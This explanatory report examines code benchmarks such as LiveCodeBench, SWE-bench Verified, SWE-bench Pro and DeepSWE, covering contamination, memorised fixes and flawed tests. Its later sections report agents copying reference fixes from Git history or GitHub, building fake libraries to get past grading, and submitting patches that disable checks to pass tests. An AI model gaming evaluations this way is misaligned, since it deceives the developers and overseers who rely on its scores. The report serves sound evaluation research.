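In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) scored each model only on problems published after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends, so the model could not have trained on them. If the developer had not announced a cutoff, they used the model's release date. The problems came from programming contests on the websites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. By May 2024 they had collected 511 problems, the oldest from May 2023, with an average of 17 tests each.

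Some models did much worse on problems published after their training cutoff. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 but almost none from September, when DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o scored lower on LeetCode problems published from November 2023, its official cutoff, onward. Mistral's Codestral solved 36.5% of the problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of later ones.

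Leaked LeetCode problems are the most likely explanation for these falls. If the contests had become harder, other models' scores should have fallen at the same time, but GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop. The falls also occurred mainly on LeetCode, while scores on AtCoder stayed fairly steady. The size of a fall in any one month is less certain, because the benchmark has only about 18 LeetCode problems per month.

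Jain and colleagues also compared scores on HumanEval+ with scores on LiveCodeBench's easy problems and found a moderate correlation of 0.72. Base models and commercial models did about equally well on both, but many open models with further training did well only on HumanEval+. One small DeepSeek model scored 59.8% on HumanEval+ and 26.3% on the easy LiveCodeBench problems. Jain and colleagues suspect that these models are overfitted to HumanEval, meaning that their training was too narrowly suited to this type of problem. The extra tests per problem in HumanEval+ do not correct for such overfitting.

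This method leaves fewer problems for testing newer models. To compare DeepSeek's models fairly with others, Jain and colleagues had to drop everything from before September 2023, which left 349 problems. They estimate that the choice of problems alone shifts scores by 1 to 1.5 percentage points, and advise caution about small differences. Somebody also has to keep adding problems, since each one becomes possible training data once it is public. A recent date guarantees only that the exact problem is new, and a contest writer may reuse an old idea that appears many times in the model's training data.

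LiveCodeBench's problems are short contest puzzles, no closer to ordinary programming than HumanEval's, and in 2024 it scored only Python. LeetCode does not publish its hidden tests, so Jain and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write programs to generate test inputs. Some of the tests may still have low coverage.

### BigCodeBench: using software libraries

BigCodeBench is meant to test more practical programming, which usually relies on libraries, collections of ready-made code for jobs such as drawing charts or downloading files. According to *An evaluation of LLM code generation capabilities through graded exercises* (2024), human annotators worked with GPT-4 to write its 1,140 problems, which use 139 libraries. One version gives the model a structured description of each function, and the other gives a plain-English request. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*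 (2026) uses the plain-English version because it is closer to how a developer might informally ask for help. Each problem involves 2.8 libraries on average, according to *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026), and unit tests decide whether the answer is correct. A model has to call these libraries correctly and combine them, which HumanEval barely tests. But BigCodeBench is also a fixed, public set of problems, so it can leak in the same way.

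### Scores near the ceiling

GPT-4 solved 88.4% of HumanEval in 2023, and Mistral Large reached 92% in 2024. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes HumanEval as quickly saturated, meaning that the top models' scores are too close to each other and to the maximum to distinguish between the models. The leading models of late 2026 are far stronger than those of 2024 and probably solve nearly every problem. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) instead reports "no saturation yet", after fitting a curve to the best HumanEval scores from 2020 to 2025. The curve levels off at 104%, which is above the maximum possible score, so this result shows only that the best score was still rising.

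In 2024, Matton and colleagues wrote that every major announcement of a model with advanced coding skills in the previous two years had included results on HumanEval, MBPP or both. Leading laboratories have since dropped other benchmarks of this generation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Laboratories have probably dropped HumanEval too, although a developer may also leave out a benchmark to save money or avoid an unflattering comparison.

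A short calculation shows why a saturated test cannot rank models. If a model solves a share *s* of *n* problems, the standard error, a measure of how much the score would vary with a different set of similar problems, is roughly:

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

Suppose one model solves 156 of HumanEval's 164 problems (95.1%) and another solves 159 (97.0%). Combining their standard errors gives a 95% margin of about 4.2 percentage points for the difference between them, more than twice the gap of 1.8. By default, Akhtar and colleagues use a more cautious calculation that replaces the number of problems with its square root, which widens the margin to about 15 points. Even a perfect model would solve only five more problems than the second model. If those two models were equally good and chance decided which of them solved each of the five, one or the other would solve all five about 6% of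 the time.

Flaws in the benchmark matter more when so few problems are left to separate the models. One vague description or memorised solution moves a score by 0.6 points, a third of the gap in this example.

Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. Benchmarks with more problems tended to be less saturated. Those with hidden test sets were no less saturated than those with public ones, but only four of the 60 had hidden test sets, so this is weak evidence. Akhtar and colleagues also point out that if a benchmark is valid, saturation may mean that models have mastered the task, which for HumanEval is writing short, self-contained Python functions.

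HumanEval is still useful for models that score well below 100%. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, models with up to 16 billion parameters scored between 2.4% and 42.7%, a range wide enough to show large differences. It is also quick to run, so a developer can use it to check that a change in training has not damaged a model's basic coding ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) suggests that a saturated benchmark can still work as a coarse filter. Solved problems may even provide some information about the strongest models, since *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that transcripts of models solving problems in saturated benchmarks helped to predict how well they would do on harder ones.

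## SWE-bench Verified: real bug reports, flawed tests and memorised fixes

SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair a real software project. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built it from 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django and the algebra system SymPy. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024, became standard in announcements of new models. OpenAI stopped reporting these scores in February 2026 because many of the subset's tests were faulty and models had seen some of the answers in training.

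### From a GitHub issue to a task

GitHub users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers merge if they accept it. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's test files, since the programmers who submitted them had probably written tests for the fix.

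They then ran these tests before and after applying the rest of the pull request, and kept only tasks where at least one test went from failing to passing (a "fail-to-pass" test). They also removed tasks with installation or runtime errors, which left 2,294.

The average issue is 195 words long, and the average project has 438,000 lines of code in about 3,000 files. The reference patch changes about 33 lines. The model's patch must pass the fail-to-pass tests and the "pass-to-pass" tests, which check that the rest of the project still works.

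The best model in 2023, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks when a search program chose which files to show it. Showing it exactly the files that the reference patch changed raised this to only 4.8%. Later systems ran the model as an agent that could search the project, edit files and run commands. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier set of 300 tasks, ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the software that connected the model to the project.

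### The 2024 review

Some of the original tasks were close to impossible. In scikit-learn-14520, a user reports that a function in a machine-learning library ignores its `copy` setting. The test requires the function to warn that the setting is deprecated, in the exact words the library's developers agreed on while discussing the pull request. The issue doesn't mention the warning.

OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to remove such tasks. Three developers separately rated each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks from 0 to 3 on how vague the description was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI took the most severe of the three ratings and dropped any task with a 2 or 3 on either question, or with another major flaw.

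This removed 68.3% of the tasks. Reviewers flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, with many tasks in both groups. OpenAI selected 500 of the roughly 540 tasks left, keeping as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour and choosing the rest at random. Most of the 500 are still short. Reviewers estimated that 196 would take less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour.

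GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, up from 16% of the original. The new set contains more easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the review had removed impossible tasks.

The review focused much less on tests that accept wrong code. Both rating questions were about unfairness to correct solutions, and reviewers could report easily cheated tests only in a box for other comments.

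### The February 2026 audit

The best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI's audit, which examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. Another team checked every problem the engineers flagged.

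The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of these 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 (35.5%), the tests required particular implementation details. In 26 (18.8%), they checked functions that were not in the description. The remaining seven (5.1%) had other flaws.

Pylint-4551 is an example of a test that insists on a detail. Pylint is a tool for checking Python code, and part of it draws diagrams of a program's structure. The issue asks for these diagrams to show type hints, the notes in which programmers state what kind of data a variable holds. The programmer who resolved it happened to write a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the new test file begins by importing that function:

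```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

This name doesn't appear in the issue. If a model puts the same code in a function with a different name, or fixes the bug without a helper function, Python stops with an import error before running any test in the file. The patch then fails even if it produces correct diagrams.

In SymPy-18199, the tests cover more than the description. The function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. The bug described in the issue is that `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` misses 0, a correct answer because 0 and 17 × 17 are both divisible by 17. But the original pull request also fixed two other issues with the function, and the tests check all three. According to its release note, the function now also supports composite (non-prime) values of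 *p*. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described bug but failed the tests for the other two.

### Sixteen per cent, not fifty-nine

The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones a strong model had struggled with. These tasks were more likely than average to have flawed tests, because flawed tests are one reason a model struggles. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Tests that o3 passed consistently cannot be impossible, but some may still be unfair if o3 passed them using memorised details.

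If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The record of 80.9% was only 2.7 points below that, which would help explain why progress had slowed.

Later models scored well above this supposed ceiling. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a ranking in which nearly all the models use the same simple agent software, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2% as of September 2026. Claude Opus 5 failed 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI considered flawed.

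A model can pass a flawed task without having memorised the fix. It might guess a conventional name like `get_annotation`, or notice and repair an unmentioned bug nearby. OpenAI described the flawed tasks as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may only have been hard, and its reviewers may have misjudged others. But a model that has seen the original fix doesn't need to guess, so memory probably contributed to some of these passes, although the score alone cannot show how many.

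OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, Django-14725, the tests require a setting called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to Django having added a setting of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2. That information could have come from Django's public release notes rather than a copy of the benchmark, but a programmer working from the issue alone would not have had it.

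### Getting models to recite the fix

OpenAI next tested the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for contamination. GPT-5 questioned each model, with 15 turns per task to elicit details that the model could have learned only in training. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, reference patch and tests, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained, and for the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

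All three models reproduced a reference patch or specific wording from a description for at least some tasks. OpenAI published one example for each model, and they differ in strength:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of Django-11099. It described the bug, in which usernames could end with a line break, and produced the correct patch, including the line numbers.
- Claude Opus 4.5 received a one-line summary of Astropy-13236, a task from an astronomy library. It named the file and the method, and quoted a comment and the four lines of code below it word for word. The fix consisted of deleting these lines, so they had been in Astropy's public code beforehand, and an agent could read them by opening the file. This is better evidence that the model had memorised the project than that it had memorised the answer.
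- GPT-5.2 received part of the description of Django-11451, which says that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It supplied the right condition, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention. OpenAI calls this the exact patch, but GPT-5.2 put the check in a different place, before the code that looks for the username under another name. Its version would turn away some valid logins.

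Reproducing a patch is strong evidence that a model's training data included the patch or a discussion of it. It does not prove that the model used the memorised patch to solve the task, since it might have found the fix anyway. A model that fails to reproduce a patch may also have been trained on it, and may have retained enough to choose the right function name. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems that were in their training data, but three examples do not show how many points of a score come from memorisation, and OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks with strong contamination.

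### How much memory helps

One way to estimate the effect is to compare benchmark tasks with similar tasks that models are less likely to have seen. Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed fixing. Without access to the project, OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks.

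Some issues mention the file, so Liang and colleagues also calculated accuracy for only the issues without file paths or import statements. On these, o3 still got 70% right, compared with 50% for mostly newer issues from the same projects and 47% for issues from other well-known projects, such as NumPy and PyTorch. General knowledge of how a project arranges its files cannot easily explain the gap between old and new issues. Clearer descriptions might explain some of it, because OpenAI selected the Verified tasks for clarity, but probably not all of it, because o3 also scored 63% on SWE-bench tasks outside the Verified set.

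In another test, Liang and colleagues showed models only the lines of code just before each change in the reference patch. The models exactly reproduced at least one change in 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus) of tasks. Some of these changes were probably short and easy to predict.

Agents do better on familiar projects even when the issues are new. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), which uses more recent issues, the best agent solved 22.96% of issues from the original SWE-bench projects and 18.89% of those from other projects, even though the other projects were generally smaller and simpler.

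In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the benchmark's projects without changing what the code does. They renamed files and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reworded the issues, reordered the code within files and rewrote the passages near the bug. A model that depends on recognising the original code should score lower on the disguised version.

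| Model | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 most leaked tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Changing the names hurt performance the most, and rewording the issues hurt it the least. Agents did most of the extra work while looking for the right place in the code. On one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but submitted the same patch both times.

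An unfamiliar name can also make code harder to understand for someone new to the project, since "ledger" describes a database query poorly. To check for this, Chen, Yang and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without it. This supports their explanation, but a drop proportional to the one on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, and chance could hide a drop that small.

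The size of the effect may also depend on how long the agents work. Vals AI used the same agent software and recorded 73.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 46.8% in the table. Its runs used about 1.8 million tokens per task, while those in the table used fewer than 70,000. A model that explores more may be able to make up for unfamiliar names. Of the three models tested on all 500 tasks, DeepSeek-v4-Flash took by far the most actions and lost the fewest points.

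Even if the disguise does lower a model's score, memorised answers would not explain the whole drop. Some of it would come from the model's general knowledge of the project, and knowing Django well is a useful skill for a programmer who works on Django. The score overstates a model's ability mainly when people use it to predict performance on private or little-known code.

### Wrong patches that pass

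Low-coverage tests, like contamination, raise scores. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, pointed out that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. They ran all of each project's tests on the passing patches from three agents, and on average 7.8% of the patches failed.

They also used a language model to write tests intended to give different results for a model's patch and the reference patch. These tests found a difference in 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference is not always an error, because an issue may allow several behaviours. In a sample of 77 such patches, Wang and colleagues judged 22 to be definitely wrong and four to be correct, and could not decide about the other 51. They estimate that wrong patches inflated the agents' scores by about six percentage points.

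One of the wrong patches was for SymPy-22714, a bug in which creating a point in a certain mode raised an error about imaginary coordinates when there were none. The reference patch corrects the check. The agent's patch turns the check off in that mode, which removes the error but also lets SymPy accept points that do have imaginary coordinates, a case the benchmark's tests don't cover.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to add tests and found 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks whose original tests were insufficient. In Seaborn-3010, for example, a function for fitting curves must handle missing data. The original test removes both the *x* and *y* values of the same point. One agent's patch passed this test but raised an error when only *x* was missing.

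They also found a fault in the scoring software, which reads test results from a log. When Django printed a test's name and result on separate lines, the software could record the wrong text as the name. Correcting these errors changed the test records for 271 of the 500 tasks. Together, the new tests and the corrected records exposed 169 wrong patches that had counted as passes.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) went further by having a language model write deliberately faulty patches. If one passed the existing tests, the model wrote a new test to catch it. The researchers ran the stronger tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents.

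| Study | Passing patches rejected | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (all project tests) | 7.8% on average | Average fall of 4.5 points |
| *UTBoost* | 169 patches | Top score fell from 55.0% to 53.6% |
| *SWE-ABS* | 2,184 patches (19.8%) | Top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2% |

The *SWE-ABS* figure is the least certain of these, because an added test can be too strict. In Django-10973, the task is to change how Django passes a password to a database program. The reference patch converts the password to text first, and 25 agent patches that skip this step fail a new test with a non-text password. The paper's summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords, so the test arguably requires an unstated detail, like the tests OpenAI criticised. *SWE-ABS* does include steps to loosen tests that reject valid alternatives, with three language models voting on which patches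 are equivalent to the reference.

### The case for continued use

The 82 flawed tasks in OpenAI's audit exceed the 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, once estimated to be flawed. Epoch AI argued that maintainers had accepted every reference patch and three reviewers had checked every task, but a maintainer's approval of a patch is weak evidence that its tests are fair to other solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but the group continued to run it in 2026, on 484 tasks that work reliably on its computers.

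According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic's release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 describe screening SWE-bench problems for signs of memorisation and excluding flagged problems from its headline scores. This removes the most obvious cases, but a screen can miss memorisation that doesn't show in a model's output. Scores also become harder to compare if each developer removes different tasks.

The benchmark can still separate models that are far apart. The 88 results in Vals AI's ranking run from 7.8% to 97.0%, and the corrections for weak tests mostly lowered agents' scores by similar amounts. When Wang and colleagues ran the full tests, the scores of their three agents each fell by between 3.8 and 5.2 points. Small differences in score are much less reliable. The corrections in *UTBoost* changed 11 of 45 places in the ranking, and those in *SWE-ABS* moved the top agent to fifth.

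The strongest models score so close to the maximum on SWE-bench Verified that Vals AI has stopped running it on new models. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended that developers report SWE-bench Pro instead.

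## SWE-bench Pro: the replacement and its audits

SWE-bench Pro is a set of 1,865 programming tasks released in 2025 by Scale AI, which sells evaluation services to AI laboratories. Its designers wanted harder tasks than those in SWE-bench Verified and less risk that models had already seen the answers. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in July 2026, after auditing the public tasks and finding about 30% of them broken. By then, other researchers had also caught agents copying the original fixes instead of writing their own.

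### Longer tasks with written requirements

In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need only one or two changed lines. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) excludes such small edits, and its reference patches change an average of 107 lines in four files. Its tasks come from 41 projects, with at most about 100 from each.

| Set | Tasks | Projects | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source | Anyone can download the tasks |
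| Held-out | 858 | 12 open-source | Private, for later checks on overfitting |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 from startups | Private, but Scale AI publishes scores |

The open-source projects all have copyleft licences such as the GPL, which let anyone copy the code but require people who distribute a modified version to release it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage companies from training commercial models on the code. The licences are only a legal deterrent, since the code is still on GitHub. The commercial set has better protection because its code was never public. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first tests of that set, solving 17.8% of it.

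To make each task, Deng and colleagues took two consecutive versions of a project and separated the changes into tests and a reference patch. People then wrote a problem statement and a list of requirements based on what the tests check. If the tests call a new function, the prompt also gives its name. This was meant to prevent failures like the one in Pylint-4551, where the tests depended on a function name that the issue didn't mention.

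In one task, the agent must add Google Books as a backup data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The requirements specify a function called `stage_from_google_books`. If Google Books returns more than one result for a book's ISBN, the code must log a warning and skip the book.

Scores depend heavily on the added requirements and function names. Without them, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions when the prompt leaves too much open. One missing requirement can therefore cause a working patch to fail the tests. Requirements that are too detailed can also give away the solution.

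### From 23.3% to 80.3%

The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI. Some of this rise came from changes in how people ran the test. The 23.3% matches GPT-5's score at medium reasoning effort in runs that Deng and colleagues limited to 50 turns and $2. At high effort, GPT-5 solved 25.9% under the same limits but 41.8% in their main results, which had no $2 limit.

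The 80.3% was Anthropic's own result for Claude Fable 5, according to Wombatech, a website that collects SWE-bench Pro scores. The top score on Scale AI's leaderboard, which uses standard agent software, was 59.1% in June 2026, for GPT-5.4. When CAIS tested the effect of agent software, GPT-5.4-mini solved 38.3% of the tasks with a simple command-line agent and 50.7% with OpenAI's Codex agent. OpenAI had reported 54.4% for the same model. The larger GPT-5.4 gained only about four points with Codex.

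### OpenAI's July 2026 audit

OpenAI began with an automated filter that examined each task's prompt, its tests and models' attempts to solve it. The filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways:

- AI agents inspected each project, ran its tests and studied the failed attempts. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.
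- Five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Neither review looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher. The filter also relied partly on failed attempts, which probably made it better at finding tests that reject good code than at finding tests that accept bad code.

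OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. Other reviewers of the benchmark supply examples:

- **Overly strict tests** include some with the same fault as those in Pylint-4551. VentureBeat, a technology news site, describes a task whose tests import a name that existed only in the original programmer's version.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out behaviour that the tests check and that a programmer could not reasonably infer. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, give an example from Vuls, a security scanner. When the scanner cannot read the name of a Mac application, the test expects it to report `Sample`, but agents that followed the instructions reported `Sample.app`.
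- **Low-coverage tests** affect a task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, that asks for a new cache, a store of recently used data. The tests cover only the error cases, so a cache that never stores anything passes.
- **Misleading prompts** point the model toward the wrong behaviour. The Decoder reports an Open Library task whose description asks for one space where the hidden test expects two.

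In another Flipt task, the tests pass only if the code reproduces a bug. The project's programmers had accidentally made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the task uses the tests from before they fixed this. One test checks whether 3 is absent from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4, and expects the answer "false", so an agent that writes the operator correctly fails the task.

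OpenAI named no replacement when it withdrew its recommendation, but called for new benchmarks that experienced developers would write specifically for testing models.

### Too strict or too lenient?

Both of OpenAI's reviews found that low-coverage tests made up a minority of the faults. This was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the public tasks, and the agent review chose it for 4.1%. An independent audit of 100 random tasks, in which Claude did much of the analysis, instead found that weak tests were the most common fault. For example, a task from NodeBB, a program for running online forums, asks the agent to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of the task's tests supply an email address.

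Datacurve, a startup, measured how often the tests graded patches incorrectly. According to VentureBeat, the company ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 random tasks and had a language model judge the patches. The tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24%. Datacurve published these figures to promote a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it reported error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%. No humans checked the model's judgements.

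Datacurve has a commercial interest, but its finding that overly strict tests were the larger problem agrees with OpenAI's audit and with later work by Scale AI. When Dan and colleagues revised the benchmark for Scale AI, they found 156 tasks whose tests required something that the instructions omitted or contradicted, and 34 with insufficient tests. The audit of 100 tasks may have reached a different result because it looked for requirements that the tests don't check. A missing check changes a verdict only if an agent gets that requirement wrong.

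### Passing 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

A score of 80.3% means the model passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Low-coverage tests could account for about 69 of these, so at least 36 must have had overly strict tests or a vague or misleading prompt. The same calculation with the agent review's lower counts gives at least 26 such tasks.

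Models can pass such tasks by guessing or from memory, as some probably did on SWE-bench Verified. An agent may also look up the fix while it works.

### Copying the fix

Each task runs in a container, a package with the project and the software it needs. The original SWE-bench Pro containers held the project's full Git commit history, including the later commit with the reference patch. An agent could find that commit with a search command and copy the fix into its answer.

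Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 copied fixes in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed. Copied fixes made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never copied fixes, and Gemini models did so in about 1% of runs.

Agents with internet access can also find the fix on GitHub. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, written for the coding-tool company Cursor, used an AI auditor to examine 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. Opus found the fix online in 57% of the runs and searched the Git history for it in 9%. It had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs. When Jain removed the Git history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

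These drops in score are much smaller than the amount of copying would suggest. If Opus 4.8 had been unable to solve any of the tasks whose fixes it retrieved, its score would have dropped by about 55 points instead of 14. Dan and colleagues saw the same pattern in a model that copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them. Agents therefore often copy fixes they could have written themselves. The prompt also affects how often they copy, and Jain saw more copying when the instructions told the agent to keep working without stopping.

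Several groups closed these routes in their own tests. CAIS replaced each project's history with a single commit and blocked access to GitHub, but warned that stronger models might find other ways around the restrictions. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that all four of its agent benchmarks were open to some form of cheating, through leaked Git history or web searches. Laguna's developers patched the containers and checked their models' runs for copying. Scores from patched and unpatched versions are not comparable.

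The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its ranking of coding agents in mid-June 2026 because models had copied fixes from the commit history. After it switched to DeepSWE, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. Under Artificial Analysis' current *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, an agent that looks up the original solution to a task gets no credit for it.

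### How reliable is DeepSWE?

DeepSWE has 113 tasks set in 91 open-source projects. Epoch AI says Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never contributed the solutions to the projects, so there is no public fix. Hand-written tests check what the program does and do not require a particular implementation. The average solution adds 668 lines, against 120 for SWE-bench Pro, but the prompts are less than half as long. In the first results, from May 2026, GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 54%. Claude Haiku 4.5, which scores 39% on SWE-bench Pro, solved none.

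Outside audits disagree about how many wrong patches DeepSWE accepts. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to pass the tests with faulty code, and it succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks. One task required encoding an index so that another program could decode it later. The faulty code kept the index in memory instead, so decoding worked only in the process that had encoded it.

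Rajan also examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and judged 12 (0.9%) wrong. *TestJack* (2026), which writes new tests aimed at possible defects in each patch, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs. The two audits used different models and runs, but much of the gap may come from what they count as an error. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches (40%) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement in the instructions, but AI reviewers dismissed most of these differences as harmless or uncertain. No person checked the verdicts, and Rajan treats the 12 as a minimum.

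### Scale AI's revised benchmark

In October 2026, Scale AI responded to the criticism with SWE-bench Pro V2, built with Reflection AI. Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89, leaving 642. The work took 23 engineers a total of 404 hours. To test a rewritten instruction, an engineer who had not seen the original task or the reference patch attempted the task from the new text. The repair counted only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests.

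The 480 repaired or discarded tasks make up 66% of the public set, about twice OpenAI's estimate. But 247 of them had problems in the scoring software or the containers. For example, the old software could not grade a correct patch if the agent had edited a data file that the tests also changed. Another 190 tasks, or 26% of the set, had faults like those in OpenAI's four categories, close to the 27.4% from OpenAI's agent review.

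V2 also blocks the agent's access to everything except the model that runs it, and grades each patch in a fresh container. The fresh container catches a different kind of cheating, in which some agents that could not download a software library built a fake one outside their patch. This would have passed under the old method.

| Model | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
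| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

These scores are higher than on the original version, even though the agents could no longer look up the fixes. Dan and colleagues examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions, including 18 that no model configuration they tried had solved on the old version. All the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. This is good evidence that the old instructions caused the failures, although extra detail can also make a fair task easier.

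The repairs did less to fix weak tests. The engineers discarded tasks when they noticed that the tests were weak, but they did not write new tests. Rajan later got faulty patches past the tests on 23 of 100 sampled V2 tasks. In one case, a security option was supposed to reject untrusted arguments, but the faulty version rejected only the two that appeared in the tests. This result does not measure how often ordinary agents submit such code, but some of the passes behind the 99.4% may be wrong. Memorisation is also still possible, since the original fixes were public before the developers trained these models.

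Dan and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that model announcements and leaderboards still widely reported SWE-bench Pro scores. Artificial Analysis changed benchmarks again that month, replacing DeepSWE with FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition that tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the code. The version Artificial Analysis adopted in November has 132 tasks, which Cognition has not made public.

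## Whether higher scores mean better software work

A high score on a coding benchmark shows that a model's code passes the tests. People often draw broader conclusions from the score, but they need separate evidence for each one, whether it is that a project's maintainers would accept the code, that the code is secure, or that a team using the model will produce more software.

### Would maintainers accept the code?

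The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), where "PR" stands for pull request. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, recruited four programmers who maintain projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks and came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

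Reviewers do not always agree, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human patches without identifying them as human-written. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. On average, they rated the human patches as about 90% of the way to being ready, so many of the rejections were probably over small matters of judgement. To allow for these rejections, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose patches were accepted on 34% of the tasks would get an adjusted score of 50%.

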